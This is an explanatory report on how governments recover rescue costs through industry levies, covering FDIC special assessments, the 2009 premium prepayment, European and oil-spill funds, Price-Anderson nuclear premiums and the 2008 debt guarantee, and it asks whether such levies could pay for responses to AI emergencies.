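# Industry Levies to Recover the Cost of Financial Rescues, and Whether They Could Pay for AI Emergencies

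## How a financial rescue is paid for

A levy is a compulsory payment that a government collects from the firms of one industry for a stated purpose. American banks pay levies to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, after more than 9,000 financial institutions had suspended operations since 1929. The levies normally cover the cost of ordinary bank failures. Sometimes the government also rescues people whom the insurance does not cover. A federal statute then requires the FDIC to recover the extra cost from the banking industry instead of leaving it with taxpayers.

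### One failed bank

Under deposit insurance, the FDIC promises to repay depositors if their bank fails, up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (individual and joint accounts are separate categories). Money above the limit is an uninsured deposit. Businesses and local governments often have uninsured deposits because a payroll account can easily exceed $250,000. Congress set a limit partly because it expected large depositors to know enough about finance to monitor how much risk their bank takes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

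Suppose a fictional bank, Alder Bank, holds $10 billion of deposits, of which $4 billion is insured and $6 billion is uninsured. It used the deposits and $1 billion from its shareholders to buy bonds and make loans worth $11 billion. Interest rates then rise, and older bonds that pay low rates lose value. Everything Alder owns would now sell for $8 billion, but it still owes its depositors $10 billion.

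Insured depositors have no need to withdraw, but uninsured depositors who understand the bank's position have a reason to act quickly. If everyone waits until the bank closes, the loss is 20 cents on each dollar of deposits. If the quickest depositors first take out $2 billion in full, $6 billion of assets remains to cover $8 billion of deposits, and the loss rises to 25 cents. Every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a stronger reason to withdraw, which produces a bank run. Runs can be very fast. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had financed nearly three-quarters of their assets with uninsured deposits, and both collapsed within 48 hours in March 2023, according to the FDIC in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's journal of rules.

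Now suppose the authority that licensed Alder closes it before any money has left and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC then sells the failed bank's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* lists the receiver's expenses first, followed by creditors who hold collateral, depositors, other creditors, and finally shareholders. Insured depositors don't have to wait for the sales, because the FDIC usually moves their accounts to a healthy bank or pays them directly, generally on the next business day, and takes their place in the payment order. Uninsured depositors do have to wait, though the FDIC may advance them part of what it expects the sales to bring in.

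The FDIC and the uninsured depositors therefore divide Alder's $8 billion in proportion to their claims. The FDIC has a claim of $4 billion, receives $3.2 billion and loses $0.8 billion. The uninsured depositors have claims of $6 billion, receive $4.8 billion and lose $1.2 billion. Shareholders get nothing. These figures remain estimates until the FDIC has sold the last asset and ended the receivership, which can take years.

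The FDIC's $0.8 billion comes from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into through quarterly premiums. Riskier banks pay higher rates, and the Fund also earns interest on its investments. The FDIC reported that the Fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 1.40 percent of insured deposits. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio was 1.48 percent (FDIC, 2026). That is about a cent and a half for each insured dollar, which is ample for one failure like Alder's but far too little for a general collapse. The US Treasury also backs the Fund.

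### When the government protects every depositor

By default, Alder's uninsured depositors bear their $1.2 billion loss. Since 1991, the law has required the FDIC to wind up a failed bank by the method that costs the Fund least, and has barred it from protecting uninsured deposits if doing so would increase the Fund's losses. Congress was reacting to the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, when the FDIC had frequently protected uninsured depositors and other creditors, according to *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis.

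The same law includes a systemic risk exception, which allows the FDIC to protect more than insured depositors when limiting protection would endanger the financial system. For instance, losses at Alder might frighten large depositors at other banks into withdrawing their money too. At least two-thirds of both the FDIC's Board and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must recommend the exception in writing. The Secretary of the Treasury then decides, in consultation with the President. Congress does not vote, so the process can be quick. The authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and invoked the exception that Sunday. Since 2010, the exception has covered only banks in receivership.

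If the officials invoke the exception for Alder, the Fund covers all $10 billion of deposits, gets $8 billion back from the sales and loses $2 billion. It would have lost $0.8 billion anyway, so the exception costs it another $1.2 billion. To get that back, the FDIC "shall recover the loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund" through one or more special assessments, under section 1823(c)(4)(G)(ii) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. These are levies that the FDIC imposes after a rescue to recover a particular loss, on top of banks' regular premiums. The word "shall" makes recovery compulsory. When some commenters on the 2023 assessment objected to any collection, the FDIC replied in the Federal Register that the law required it.

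The FDIC can charge the cost to insured banks, to the holding companies that own them, or to both, but it needs the Treasury Secretary's agreement to charge holding companies. It cannot charge the depositors whose $1.2 billion the rescue saved, although they are its most obvious beneficiaries. A special assessment therefore does nothing about one drawback that the Congressional Research Service sees in the exception, which is that large depositors have less reason to worry about their bank's risks if they expect a rescue (a problem economists call moral hazard).

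To divide the $1.2 billion among the surviving banks, the FDIC needs an assessment base, the quantity to which it applies the levy's rate. Suppose it chooses uninsured deposits, and the banks hold $600 billion of them. A rate of 20 basis points (0.2%) raises the full sum, and a bank with $50 billion of uninsured deposits owes $100 million. If the base were total assets instead, the banks would owe different shares of the $1.2 billion.

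The statute lets the FDIC choose the base, but requires it to consider the types of entities that benefit from the rescue, economic conditions, the effects on the industry, and any other factors it deems appropriate and relevant. These factors can conflict. In 2023 the FDIC reasoned that the banks most exposed to a run had gained most from stopping it, but those banks may also be short of cash soon afterwards. The FDIC can spread out the payments, because the statute lets it set the timetable. It cannot forgive the debt, because the U.S. Code requires rates "sufficient to cover the losses." If the FDIC collects more than the actual loss, the excess goes into the Fund.

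### Five ways to pay

Premiums and a special assessment are enough to cover the cost of Alder's rescue. Governments can also fund rescues from other sources, which differ mainly in who pays and when.

| Way to pay | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regular premiums | All insured banks, including those that later fail | Every quarter, before any particular failure |
| Guarantee fees | Firms that choose to use a government guarantee | While the guarantee is in use |
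| Special assessments | Surviving banks, their holding companies, or both | After the rescue |
| General taxes | Taxpayers at large | Later, if the government borrows to meet the cost at once |
| Damages | The firm or people at fault, or their insurers | After a settlement or judgment |

Premiums come closest to ordinary insurance, because a bank that fails has already paid in. A special assessment is charged after the failure, so the failed bank does not contribute. The Congressional Research Service notes that protecting uninsured depositors shifts costs to banks that did not fail. Had the insurance covered all deposits from the start, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would have helped build a fund large enough to cover those deposits. A special assessment can also have far fewer payers. The FDIC counted 4,238 insured institutions in mid-2026, but only 110 banks paid the special assessment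 that followed the 2023 failures.

A guarantee fee is a price rather than a levy, strictly speaking, because a firm can decline the guarantee and pay nothing. If Alder had been sound but unable to borrow in a panic, the government could have promised to repay Alder's new lenders if Alder defaulted, and charged Alder for the promise. However, officials must set the fee before they know the losses. If the fees for the FDIC's 2008 guarantee had not covered its losses, the FDIC would have imposed a special assessment on all insured institutions, including those that had declined the guarantee.

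Paying from general taxes spreads the cost most widely, but it normally needs a decision by Congress. In October 2008, Congress had just very reluctantly funded the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which the Treasury used to put capital into banks. Officials considered asking for another appropriation to back guarantees of bank debt but, according to the FDIC, believed Congress would refuse.

The rescues in that crisis cost taxpayers less than almost anyone had predicted. In March 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected the relief program to cost $356 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* reviewed 23 rescue programs in 2018. Nineteen had brought in more cash than they had paid out, and only one of the programs for the financial sector had lost money. The government had mostly lent money, bought shares or sold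 guarantees, so it collected repayments, dividends and fees once markets recovered. The cash totals overstate how well the government did, since they leave out its borrowing costs and the risk it took.

Damages are the only one of the five methods that requires proof of fault. After Alder fails, the FDIC as receiver keeps any claims against Alder's former directors and officers, even if another bank buys the rest of the business. Money from those claims reduces the loss that other banks have to cover. Suing Alder itself would achieve little, because an ordinary claim for damages ranks behind the depositors and the $8 billion does not cover even them. The practical argument for charging the industry is that the firm at fault usually cannot pay by the time of the rescue. Banks that avoided Alder's mistakes can fairly object to paying for them.

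### Two American cases and the question about AI

In October 2008, with credit markets frozen, the FDIC guaranteed newly issued debt of banks and their holding companies in return for a fee. The fees far exceeded the program's losses, so the FDIC never had to impose the special assessment that would have covered a shortfall.

In March 2023 the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to protect every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The two banks had reported an estimated $231.1 billion of uninsured deposits for 2022. The FDIC then charged the resulting loss, which it put at $16.7 billion as of September 2025, to the 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits.

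Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, might one day leave a government with a similar bill. Suppose one of their models causes a sudden danger and the government spends $1.2 billion on an urgent response. To recover the money from the industry as the FDIC would for Alder, the government would need some equivalent of the cash the FDIC had in the Fund on the first day, the statute that named the payers, and the regular reports it used to work out each bank's share.

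Two features of the banking case may not apply to AI emergencies. The FDIC got back $8 billion of its $10 billion by selling Alder's assets, but a government can recover little of what it spends on emergency staff and equipment. Unlike Alder, a developer whose model caused the harm might still be solvent, and its competitors could then ask why the government does not simply claim damages from that developer.

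Even if the kind of levy that recovers the cost of bank rescues could pay for the response to an AI emergency, and every developer paid it on time, the developers might not bear the full cost. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up poorer because of a levy, as distinct from who pays it. A developer that can raise its prices passes part of the cost to its customers, and with more than a billion people using AI, many of those customers are the taxpayers the levy is supposed to spare.

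## Choosing when to charge: before, during or after the emergency

A government designing a levy first has to decide when firms will pay it. It can collect money in good years and save it, sell protection during the emergency, or spend first and bill the industry afterwards. Four questions help to compare these options.

| When firms pay | Is cash ready on the day? | Does the failed firm pay? | Does the bill come when firms are weakest? | Can riskier firms pay more? |
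|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, into a standing fund | Yes, up to the size of the fund | Yes | No, unless the fund runs out | Yes, if officials can measure risk in advance |
| During, as guarantee fees | Fees come in gradually, but the government pays out only on defaults | Yes, until it defaults | Yes, though firms can decline | Yes, but officials set the fee before they know the losses |
| After, as a levy on the industry | No, so somebody has to lend | Usually not | Yes, unless officials delay it | Yes, but too late to prevent this emergency |

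Guarantee fees, which the FDIC charged during the 2008 financial crisis, work only when firms want a guarantee the government can sell. In other emergencies, the government has to choose between charging firms before the emergency and charging them after it.

### Two funds that charge in advance

Every bank in 21 European Union countries, along with some investment firms, had to pay each year into the Single Resolution Fund, a shared fund for dealing with failing banks. They paid €11.3 billion in 2023, the last year of an eight-year build-up to about €77.6 billion, according to *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023) by the Single Resolution Board, the agency that runs the fund.

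The fund's target is at least 1 percent of covered deposits, the European term for insured deposits. At the end of 2025 it held more than €81 billion and still met the target, so the Single Resolution Board expected to charge banks nothing in 2026, for the third year in a row. The money is available before a bank fails, and almost any bank that fails will have contributed to it.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in the United States also collects in advance, but it relies much more on the company at fault to pay. Congress created the fund in 1986 and began to finance it in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Most of the money came from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, which started at 5 cents a barrel and later rose to 9 cents. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional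 Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

The law lets officials spend up to $150 million of that a year without a new vote of Congress, and caps spending from the fund on any single spill at $1.5 billion. After paying for an urgent response, the government recovers the cost from whoever spilled the oil. BP and the other companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill paid about $67 billion themselves, roughly seven times what the fund holds. The Congressional Research Service warns that a similar spill by different companies could turn out differently. If the fund ran short, claimants would have to wait, because the U.S. Code allows payment only from the fund, in the order in which claims are finally decided.

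An AI emergency may resemble an oil spill more than a bank failure, since the company at fault might well survive to repay the government. But the oil tax is a cruder model, because careful and careless companies pay the same 9 cents a barrel. In 2011 the US Internal Revenue Service concluded that crude oil made from oil sands was exempt, although the fund financed by the tax can still pay to clean it up.

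Both funds also show how easily advance charges stop. The oil tax expired at the end of 1994, and Congress did not restart it until 2006, when the fund was down to $485 million. The tax lapsed again for all of 2019, and the IRS confirmed that it expired again on December 31, 2025. Letting it expire was defensible because the fund's interest alone had recently exceeded its spending.

Similarly, from 1996 to 2006, the law stopped the FDIC from charging most healthy American banks premiums as long as its fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. According to *Crisis and Response*, the FDIC's history of the years 2008 to 2013, at least 90 percent of insured institutions paid nothing at any given time, although the industry was prosperous. The fund fell from 1.33 percent of insured deposits to 1.21 percent over the decade. A fund looks full in the same years that firms can most easily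 pay, so the charge tends to stop in those years.

### How the FDIC ran short in 2009

The Deposit Insurance Fund held $52.8 billion in March 2008. Twenty-five banks failed that year and 140 the next. The FDIC raised every bank's premium rate by 7 basis points at the start of 2009, and then imposed a one-off assessment of $5.5 billion, which it collected on September 30.

The FDIC charged the assessment at a bad time, in a quarter when insured banks as a group lost $3.7 billion. The assessment also failed in its purpose of keeping the Fund's balance above zero. The balance was already negative at the end of September and was minus $20.9 billion by the end of the year.

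The FDIC still had cash when the Fund's balance was negative, because it subtracts the expected cost of future failures from the balance as soon as it foresees them. At the end of 2009 it expected to lose another $44 billion. But the Fund's liquid assets (cash and government bonds that the FDIC could quickly sell) had also fallen, from over $53 billion to just under $30 billion in the year to June 2009. In September the FDIC projected that, from early 2010, it would need more cash than these assets could provide.

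The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks to pay their regular premiums early, for the last quarter of 2009 and all of 2010, 2011 and 2012, instead of imposing another one-off assessment. On December 30, 2009, it collected $45.7 billion, more than eight times what the earlier one-off assessment had raised.

Prepayment was easier on banks than a one-off assessment because they could record the expense gradually. A bank that owed $2.5 million in premiums every quarter, for example, would pay $32.5 million in December, since the order covered 13 quarters. Its cash would fall by that amount, but it would gain an asset, the insurance it had paid for and not yet used. Each quarter it would use up some of this insurance and record a $2.5 million expense, as it would have without prepaying. A one-off assessment of $32.5 million would have reduced its earnings and capital immediately.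 Regulators also gave the prepaid premiums a risk weight of zero, so banks needed no extra capital to hold them.

The plan still required banks to have spare cash. Even after paying, they held an average of 8.0 percent of their assets in cash and balances at other institutions, compared with 5.0 percent from 2003 to 2007. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, supported the plan even though its members had to pay.

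Prepayment raised no new money, however. The FDIC had collected the next three years' premiums early, and the Fund's balance stayed negative until the second quarter of 2011. Prepayment also depends on firms already owing a regular, predictable charge. AI developers pay no such premium today, so they would have nothing to prepay in an emergency.

The FDIC later found that the Fund would have needed more than 2 percent of insured deposits before each of the two banking crises since 1950 to keep premiums steady and its balance positive throughout. The FDIC made 2 percent its long-term goal, but the Fund had still not reached it by mid-2026, when it stood at 1.48 percent.

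The crisis also exposed problems in charging for risk. The FDIC had based premiums for the safest category of large banks on supervisors' ratings and the credit ratings on the banks' long-term debt, but these ratings had often been slow to show that a bank was deteriorating. It added financial ratios to the formula in 2009 and later revised its methods using data from the 489 bank failures between 2008 and 2013. Officials who wanted to price the risk of an AI emergency would have no comparable record.

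### Charging after the event

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up a way to wind up a giant financial company whose collapse would threaten the whole system. The FDIC becomes the receiver and pays for the work from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which is a fund only in name. It is "inactive and unfunded" until the receivership begins, as the FDIC puts it. Under the U.S. Code, the money then moves as follows:

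1. The FDIC borrows from the Treasury. For the first 30 days it can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's total assets, or $50 billion for a company with $500 billion.
2. Once the FDIC has valued the assets, the limit becomes 90 percent of the fair value of those available for repayment. If they are worth $300 billion, the FDIC can borrow up to $270 billion. It must first agree with the Treasury on a plan showing how asset sales and levies will repay the loan with interest.
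3. The FDIC sells assets and repays what it can.
4. If that will not clear the debt within 60 months, the FDIC charges creditors who received more than an ordinary liquidation would have given them. They have to return the difference, apart from payments that were essential to keep the business running.
5. If there is still a gap, the FDIC charges other financial companies, mainly those with at least $50 billion in assets.

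The fourth step comes close to making the failed firm pay, because it takes money back from people who had lent to it or done business with it. The fifth charges its competitors. The FDIC must charge larger and riskier companies at higher rates, and must allow for economic conditions so that charges fall in bad times. With the Treasury's approval, it can also extend the 60-month period to avoid serious harm to the financial system.

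The formula for dividing the bill must take account of risks from the previous ten years that contributed to the failure. Publishing the formula in advance might make firms more careful, though a levy imposed afterwards can't change what they have already done. Nobody knows how well any of this works on a giant bank. The FDIC had yet to wind one up when it published its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024).

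Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of nuclear power plants make a binding promise before an accident and pay most of the money after it. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally by paying "retrospective premiums" of up to $158.0 million per reactor. Some proposals for insuring AI developers imitate this system.

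With 95 reactors in the scheme, the premiums could raise $15.0 billion, and the site's own insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the maximum premium to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, because no accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

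The system lets reactor owners keep their money until it is needed. In a typical year they pay only for the first layer, which costs about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. After an accident they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they can't be ruined by having to pay the whole bill at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can also postpone part of the charge for a company with several reactors if paying it would cause undue hardship.

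The owner of the damaged reactor owes a share like every other reactor owner's. If it cannot pay, the Commission can cover the premium and secure repayment with a claim on the plant and its revenue.

The scheme matches charges to risk only very roughly. A well-run reactor owes as much as a badly run one, and reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. A proposed plant made up of six 77-megawatt reactors would therefore owe none, although it would produce 462 megawatts in total.

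Critics object more to the overall cap, which they regard as a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid the rest, and the Act leaves it free to impose a further levy on reactor owners.

Both of these schemes put the duty to pay into law before anything has gone wrong. In 2010 the US government tried to impose such a duty after a rescue. It proposed a yearly fee of 0.15 percent on certain liabilities of financial companies with more than $50 billion in assets, to recover the cost of the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The fee would have raised an estimated $90 billion to $117 billion over 10 to 12 years, but Congress never passed it.

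### The IMF's case for charging in advance

In September 2009 the leaders of the G-20, a group of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) how the financial industry could pay for rescues. *Financial Sector Taxation* (Claessens, Keen and Pazarbasioglu, 2010) contains the IMF staff's answer and the research behind it. The staff proposed a "Financial Stability Contribution", which all financial institutions would pay in advance. Each type of institution would start at a flat rate, and riskier firms would later pay more.

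One argument was that it is unfair for taxpayers to cover the losses in bad times while owners keep the profits in good times, and that this gives owners a reason to take too much risk. Charging firms only after a rescue has a similar weakness, because firms that have failed don't pay. The staff also worried that voters who resented one rescue might refuse to allow the next, even if the economy badly needed it.

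For the crisis that had already happened, however, the staff preferred a "backward-looking" charge based on each firm's past balance sheet. A firm cannot shrink a past balance sheet, so it has almost no way to avoid the charge and no reason to change its business in response. This means the charge does nothing to make firms safer. Firms may also challenge it legally as retrospective taxation.

The IMF (2012) suggested that levies could build an advance fund worth 2 to 3 percent of a country's GDP (its yearly economic output), roughly the average direct cost of the recent crisis. But in the advanced G-20 economies, government pledges, including guarantees, averaged 25 percent of GDP, while the cost after repayments averaged 2.8 percent. A fund that could cover the final loss would still be much too small to back all the pledges a government might have to make during a panic.

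The IMF's proposals met strong objections in some countries. A common objection to any standing fund is that visibly setting money aside encourages rescues and so adds to moral hazard. Officials may find it easier to spend the fund than to impose losses on creditors, and banks that have paid in for years may feel entitled to a rescue.

The IMF staff's answer was to restrict what the money could pay for. It would help the authorities wind up weak firms in an orderly way, and such arrangements were "emphatically not for bail outs". Similarly, the authorities can draw on Europe's fund only after exhausting other options, such as making the failed bank's creditors absorb losses, according to A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026).

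The IMF staff also allowed for having no separate fund. Firms would still pay in advance, but the money would go into general revenue. This avoids building up a visible reserve, but it works only if the government saves the money or uses it to reduce its debt. Otherwise, the government would have to borrow when the emergency came.

Rescues also happen without a fund. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $29 billion to help another bank buy the investment bank Bear Stearns, and opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG. Neither company had paid into a fund for its own rescue. The objection therefore applies more to loose rules for spending a fund than to the fund itself. It is also weaker when the money would pay for emergency staff and equipment, because none of it would go to the creditors of the company at fault. Developers might still take less care if they expected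 the fund to cover the cost, which is a good reason to recover the money from whoever caused the damage, as the oil spill fund does.

### Who lends on the first day

A levy charged after an emergency brings in nothing on the first day, so someone has to lend the money until the industry pays. This loan is called bridging finance.

The Price-Anderson figures show how large the loan can be. Suppose a nuclear accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance covers $0.5 billion, so the owners of the 95 reactors owe $100 million per reactor. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, which raises about $2.3 billion in the first year. If the victims are due all their compensation that year, the loan has to cover the remaining $7.2 billion or so. The owners will take just over four years to pay everything they owe.

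The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* addresses this problem by requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to either ask Congress for the missing money or borrow it from the Treasury. The premiums later repay the money with interest. But the Commission can borrow only as much as Congress has approved in a spending law, so the victims might have to wait for a vote.

The Orderly Liquidation Fund avoids that delay because the Treasury Secretary already has the power to lend. But a surcharge raises the loan's interest rate above what companies normally pay to borrow, whereas a nuclear loan would carry only the Treasury's own rate.

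Standing funds also need a lender in case losses exceed what they hold. In the early 1990s the FDIC borrowed up to $15 billion from the Federal Financing Bank, a lender inside the Treasury, and had repaid it all by August 1993. In 2009 Congress raised the FDIC's separate credit line with the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. Banks would have had to repay any borrowing through their assessments.

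The FDIC never drew on that credit in 2009, but the larger cushion against unexpected failures allowed it to make its one-off assessment on banks smaller than it had first planned. It chose prepaid premiums over a loan because banks would eventually have had to pay the interest on a loan, and because it wanted the Fund's money to come directly from the industry.

Officials may also avoid borrowing for political reasons. A critical article in American Banker blames lobbying by big banks for the defeat of proposals to fill the Orderly Liquidation Fund in advance. It argues that the FDIC now has very strong incentives not to ask the Treasury for money. If that is right, an agency could have a credit line and still draw on it too late.

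The lender also needs to know where repayment will come from. The FDIC can sell a failed bank's assets, and is working with the Federal Financing Bank on a permanent facility to turn them into cash quickly, according to Traders Union's *FDIC outlines bank resolution overhaul and assessment cuts*. After an AI emergency, the government would have almost nothing to sell. Unless it could recover the money from the developer at fault, repayment would depend on the levy. If no law yet required developers to pay one, taxpayers would have to put up the money.

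## Pricing a guarantee during the emergency: the 2008 program

A guarantee needs little money on the first day, because the government pays only if a borrower defaults. In October 2008 the FDIC used one to reopen the market for bank debt. Under its Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, it promised to repay investors who lent to American banks and their parent companies, and charged the borrowers a fee. The fees came to several times the program's losses, but they were much lower than private investors would have charged for the same risk, so comparing fees with losses is not enough to tell whether the program made a profit.

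### Why officials used the FDIC

Banks normally repay maturing debt by issuing new debt. This became almost impossible after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. American banks issued $661 million of debt that month, 94 percent less than in September 2007, according to *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which oversaw the Treasury's rescue spending. Even a sound bank that could not replace its old debt would have had to sell assets quickly or stop lending.

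Several European governments had already promised to guarantee their banks' debt. American officials worried that investors would move their money to those countries, so they wanted a similar guarantee within days. They did not expect Congress to vote for more money, and they believed the Federal Reserve had no legal power to guarantee bank debt directly. According to the FDIC's history of the program, they saw the systemic risk exception, the emergency power that the FDIC would use again in 2023, as their only option.

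Until then, most people had understood the exception as a way to rescue one troubled bank, but the FDIC read it as covering a danger to the whole banking system. Leaders of the House and Senate supported the plan before its announcement on October 14, although Congress did not vote on it. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found some support for the FDIC's reading but considered it open to question.

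### What the FDIC promised

The FDIC's final rule, *Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (2008), contained two guarantees. The first covered new "senior unsecured" debt, which is borrowing without collateral that a firm must repay before its lower-ranking debts.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had first asked the FDIC for a much broader guarantee, covering all the liabilities of banks and their holding companies, according to a 2018 account by Michael Krimminger, who was a senior FDIC adviser in 2008. The FDIC feared that such a huge promise would make people doubt its promise to insured depositors as well. It also saw little reason to protect investors who had bought bank debt before the program and had already accepted the risk.

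The FDIC therefore limited how much guaranteed debt each firm could issue. The usual limit was 125 percent of the senior unsecured debt the firm had outstanding at the end of September 2008 that was due by the following June. A bank with $4 billion of such debt could issue $5 billion with the guarantee, enough to replace the old debt and borrow another $1 billion.

The first version of the guarantee nearly failed because it might have paid too slowly. The FDIC planned to pay investors after a bank failed or a holding company filed for bankruptcy, much as it pays insured depositors. But bond investors expect each payment on the day it is due. The rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that, on those terms, it could not give the guaranteed debt the US government's top rating. In November the FDIC agreed to pay as soon as a borrower missed a payment, and to keep making the scheduled payments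 until the debt matured. Several large banks then issued $17 billion of guaranteed debt before the end of the month.

The second guarantee covered all deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit in checking accounts that paid no interest, which businesses often use for payroll. Small banks had worried that business customers would move these accounts to banks that seemed too big to fail. A participating bank paid 10 basis points a year on the extra coverage. For a payroll account of $1.25 million, it would owe $1,000 a year on the $1 million above the limit.

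### The dispute over the fee

Officials agreed to charge for the debt guarantee but disagreed about how much. Some argued for a minimal fee, so that more firms would join. Others wanted banks to pay what they had paid to borrow in normal times, or wanted a fee high enough to cover the defaults the FDIC could expect.

A high fee would have given the FDIC more money to cover losses, but Krimminger considered overpricing the most important danger. Sound firms could decline an expensive guarantee, leaving the FDIC to cover the weakest firms. Investors might then treat joining as a sign of weakness, which would make the panic worse. A fee that was too low would not compensate the FDIC for the risk and would encourage banks to keep using the guarantee after the panic ended.

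On October 14, the FDIC (2008) announced a flat fee of 75 basis points a year. It measured the price of the risk with credit default swaps, contracts in which one party makes regular payments and the other compensates it if a named borrower defaults. The fee was substantially above the normal cost of these contracts but far below their cost in the panic. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, said that the program "does not rely on taxpayer funding."

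Some firms objected that 75 basis points was too much for short-term debt. The FDIC also concluded that the flat fee would undercharge for long-term debt, so the final rule used three rates:

| Time until the debt matures | Yearly fee |
|---|---|
| 180 days or less | 50 basis points |
| 181 to 364 days | 75 basis points |
| 365 days or more | 100 basis points |

From December 2008 the guarantee no longer covered debt that matured within 30 days, because the market for such debt had begun to recover. A holding company paid another 10 basis points if banks made up less than half of its assets.

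A bank that issued a two-year, $1 billion note in December 2008 would have owed $20 million for the guarantee, at 100 basis points (1 percent) a year. It would have paid the full fee when it issued the note and recorded the expense gradually over the two years.

A strong bank and a weaker one paid the same $20 million. The FDIC told the Congressional Oversight Panel that it had considered charging riskier firms more, but that this was impractical because it had little time and had opened the program to firms that were not insured banks. Britain charged riskier banks more by adding to a flat base fee an amount based on the price of each bank's credit default swaps in an earlier period. A few very large firms issued most of the guaranteed debt in the United States, so the FDIC could probably have used a similar formula for them and kept the simple table for everyone else.

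In 2009 the FDIC raised the price to encourage firms to borrow without its guarantee. The FDIC's *Amendment of the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (2009) moved the deadline for issuing guaranteed debt from June 30 to October 31, and added surcharges on debt issued from April 1 with a term of at least a year. Insured banks paid an extra 10 basis points a year and other firms paid 20. These surcharges rose to 25 and 50 basis points for debt issued after June 2009 or maturing after June 2012.

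For the same two-year note issued in August 2009, a bank would have paid $25 million and a holding company $30 million. By then many firms could borrow cheaply enough on their own. Guaranteed debt deals fell from 60 in the first quarter of 2009 to eight in the third. The FDIC kept an emergency facility open until April 2010 for firms that still could not borrow, but none used it. Its fee was at least 300 basis points, or $60 million for the two-year note.

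### Keeping sound firms in the program

In a voluntary scheme with one price, the firms most likely to cause losses have the most reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 100 firms each want to borrow $1 billion for a year. Ninety are sound, and the guarantor expects to lose $2 million on each. The other ten are weak, with an expected loss of $60 million each. The total expected loss is $780 million, so a fee of $7.8 million per firm would cover it if all 100 joined.

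Now suppose investors will lend to a sound firm without a guarantee for an extra $5 million in interest. The 90 sound firms decline the guarantee and save $2.8 million each. The ten weak firms stay and pay $78 million in total, against expected losses of $600 million. If the guarantor raises the fee to cover those losses, the sound firms have even less reason to return.

In a panic, investors might instead demand an extra $20 million from a sound firm. The $7.8 million fee is then a bargain for every firm, so the guarantor keeps the 90 firms whose fees cover the losses on the other ten. This is a good argument for pricing a guarantee below the market during an emergency. It also explains why the same fee can attract a worse group of firms once the panic ends.

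Besides setting a price, the FDIC enrolled every eligible firm automatically and charged nothing for the first 30 days. Firms had until December 5, 2008, to leave either guarantee or both. All the companies in a banking group had to make the same choice about the debt guarantee, so a group could not enroll only its weakest company. The government also told the nine largest banks to join when it required them to accept capital from the Treasury. This gave the FDIC some protection, because that capital could absorb a bank's losses before the bank defaulted.

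A firm could also exploit the guarantee by using it only for its riskiest debt. The FDIC therefore generally required participants to use up their limit of guaranteed debt before issuing unguaranteed debt. For a fee of 37.5 basis points on its entire limit, a firm could buy the right to issue longer-term unguaranteed debt at any time. A firm with a $5 billion limit would pay $18.75 million.

The FDIC charged all firms nearly the same fee and protected itself most directly by turning weak ones away. Supervisors rate American banks from 1 (best) to 5, and the FDIC never let banks rated 4 or 5 issue guaranteed debt. It soon restricted many banks rated 3, as well as new banks, which fail more often than established ones. In all, it limited more than 1,600 banks and savings institutions, or about 35 percent of those that had joined by the end of 2008, and about 1,400 holding companies and other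 affiliates.

These controls did not stop every abuse. Coastal Community Investments, which owned two banks in Florida, had defaulted on a $3 million loan. The loan was secured, so it did not count toward the firm's limit, but employees described it as unsecured. This let the company borrow $3.75 million, 125 percent of the original loan, with an FDIC guarantee. The company used the new loan to pay off the old one and then defaulted again, and the FDIC paid just over $3.8 million. A court later sent three people to prison.

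### Who used the program and what it cost

About 14,000 firms were eligible for the debt guarantee, and about half stayed in after the free period. Most of those that left had less than $1 billion in assets and rarely issued this kind of debt. Only 121 firms issued guaranteed debt, and fewer than 50 of them accounted for almost all of it.

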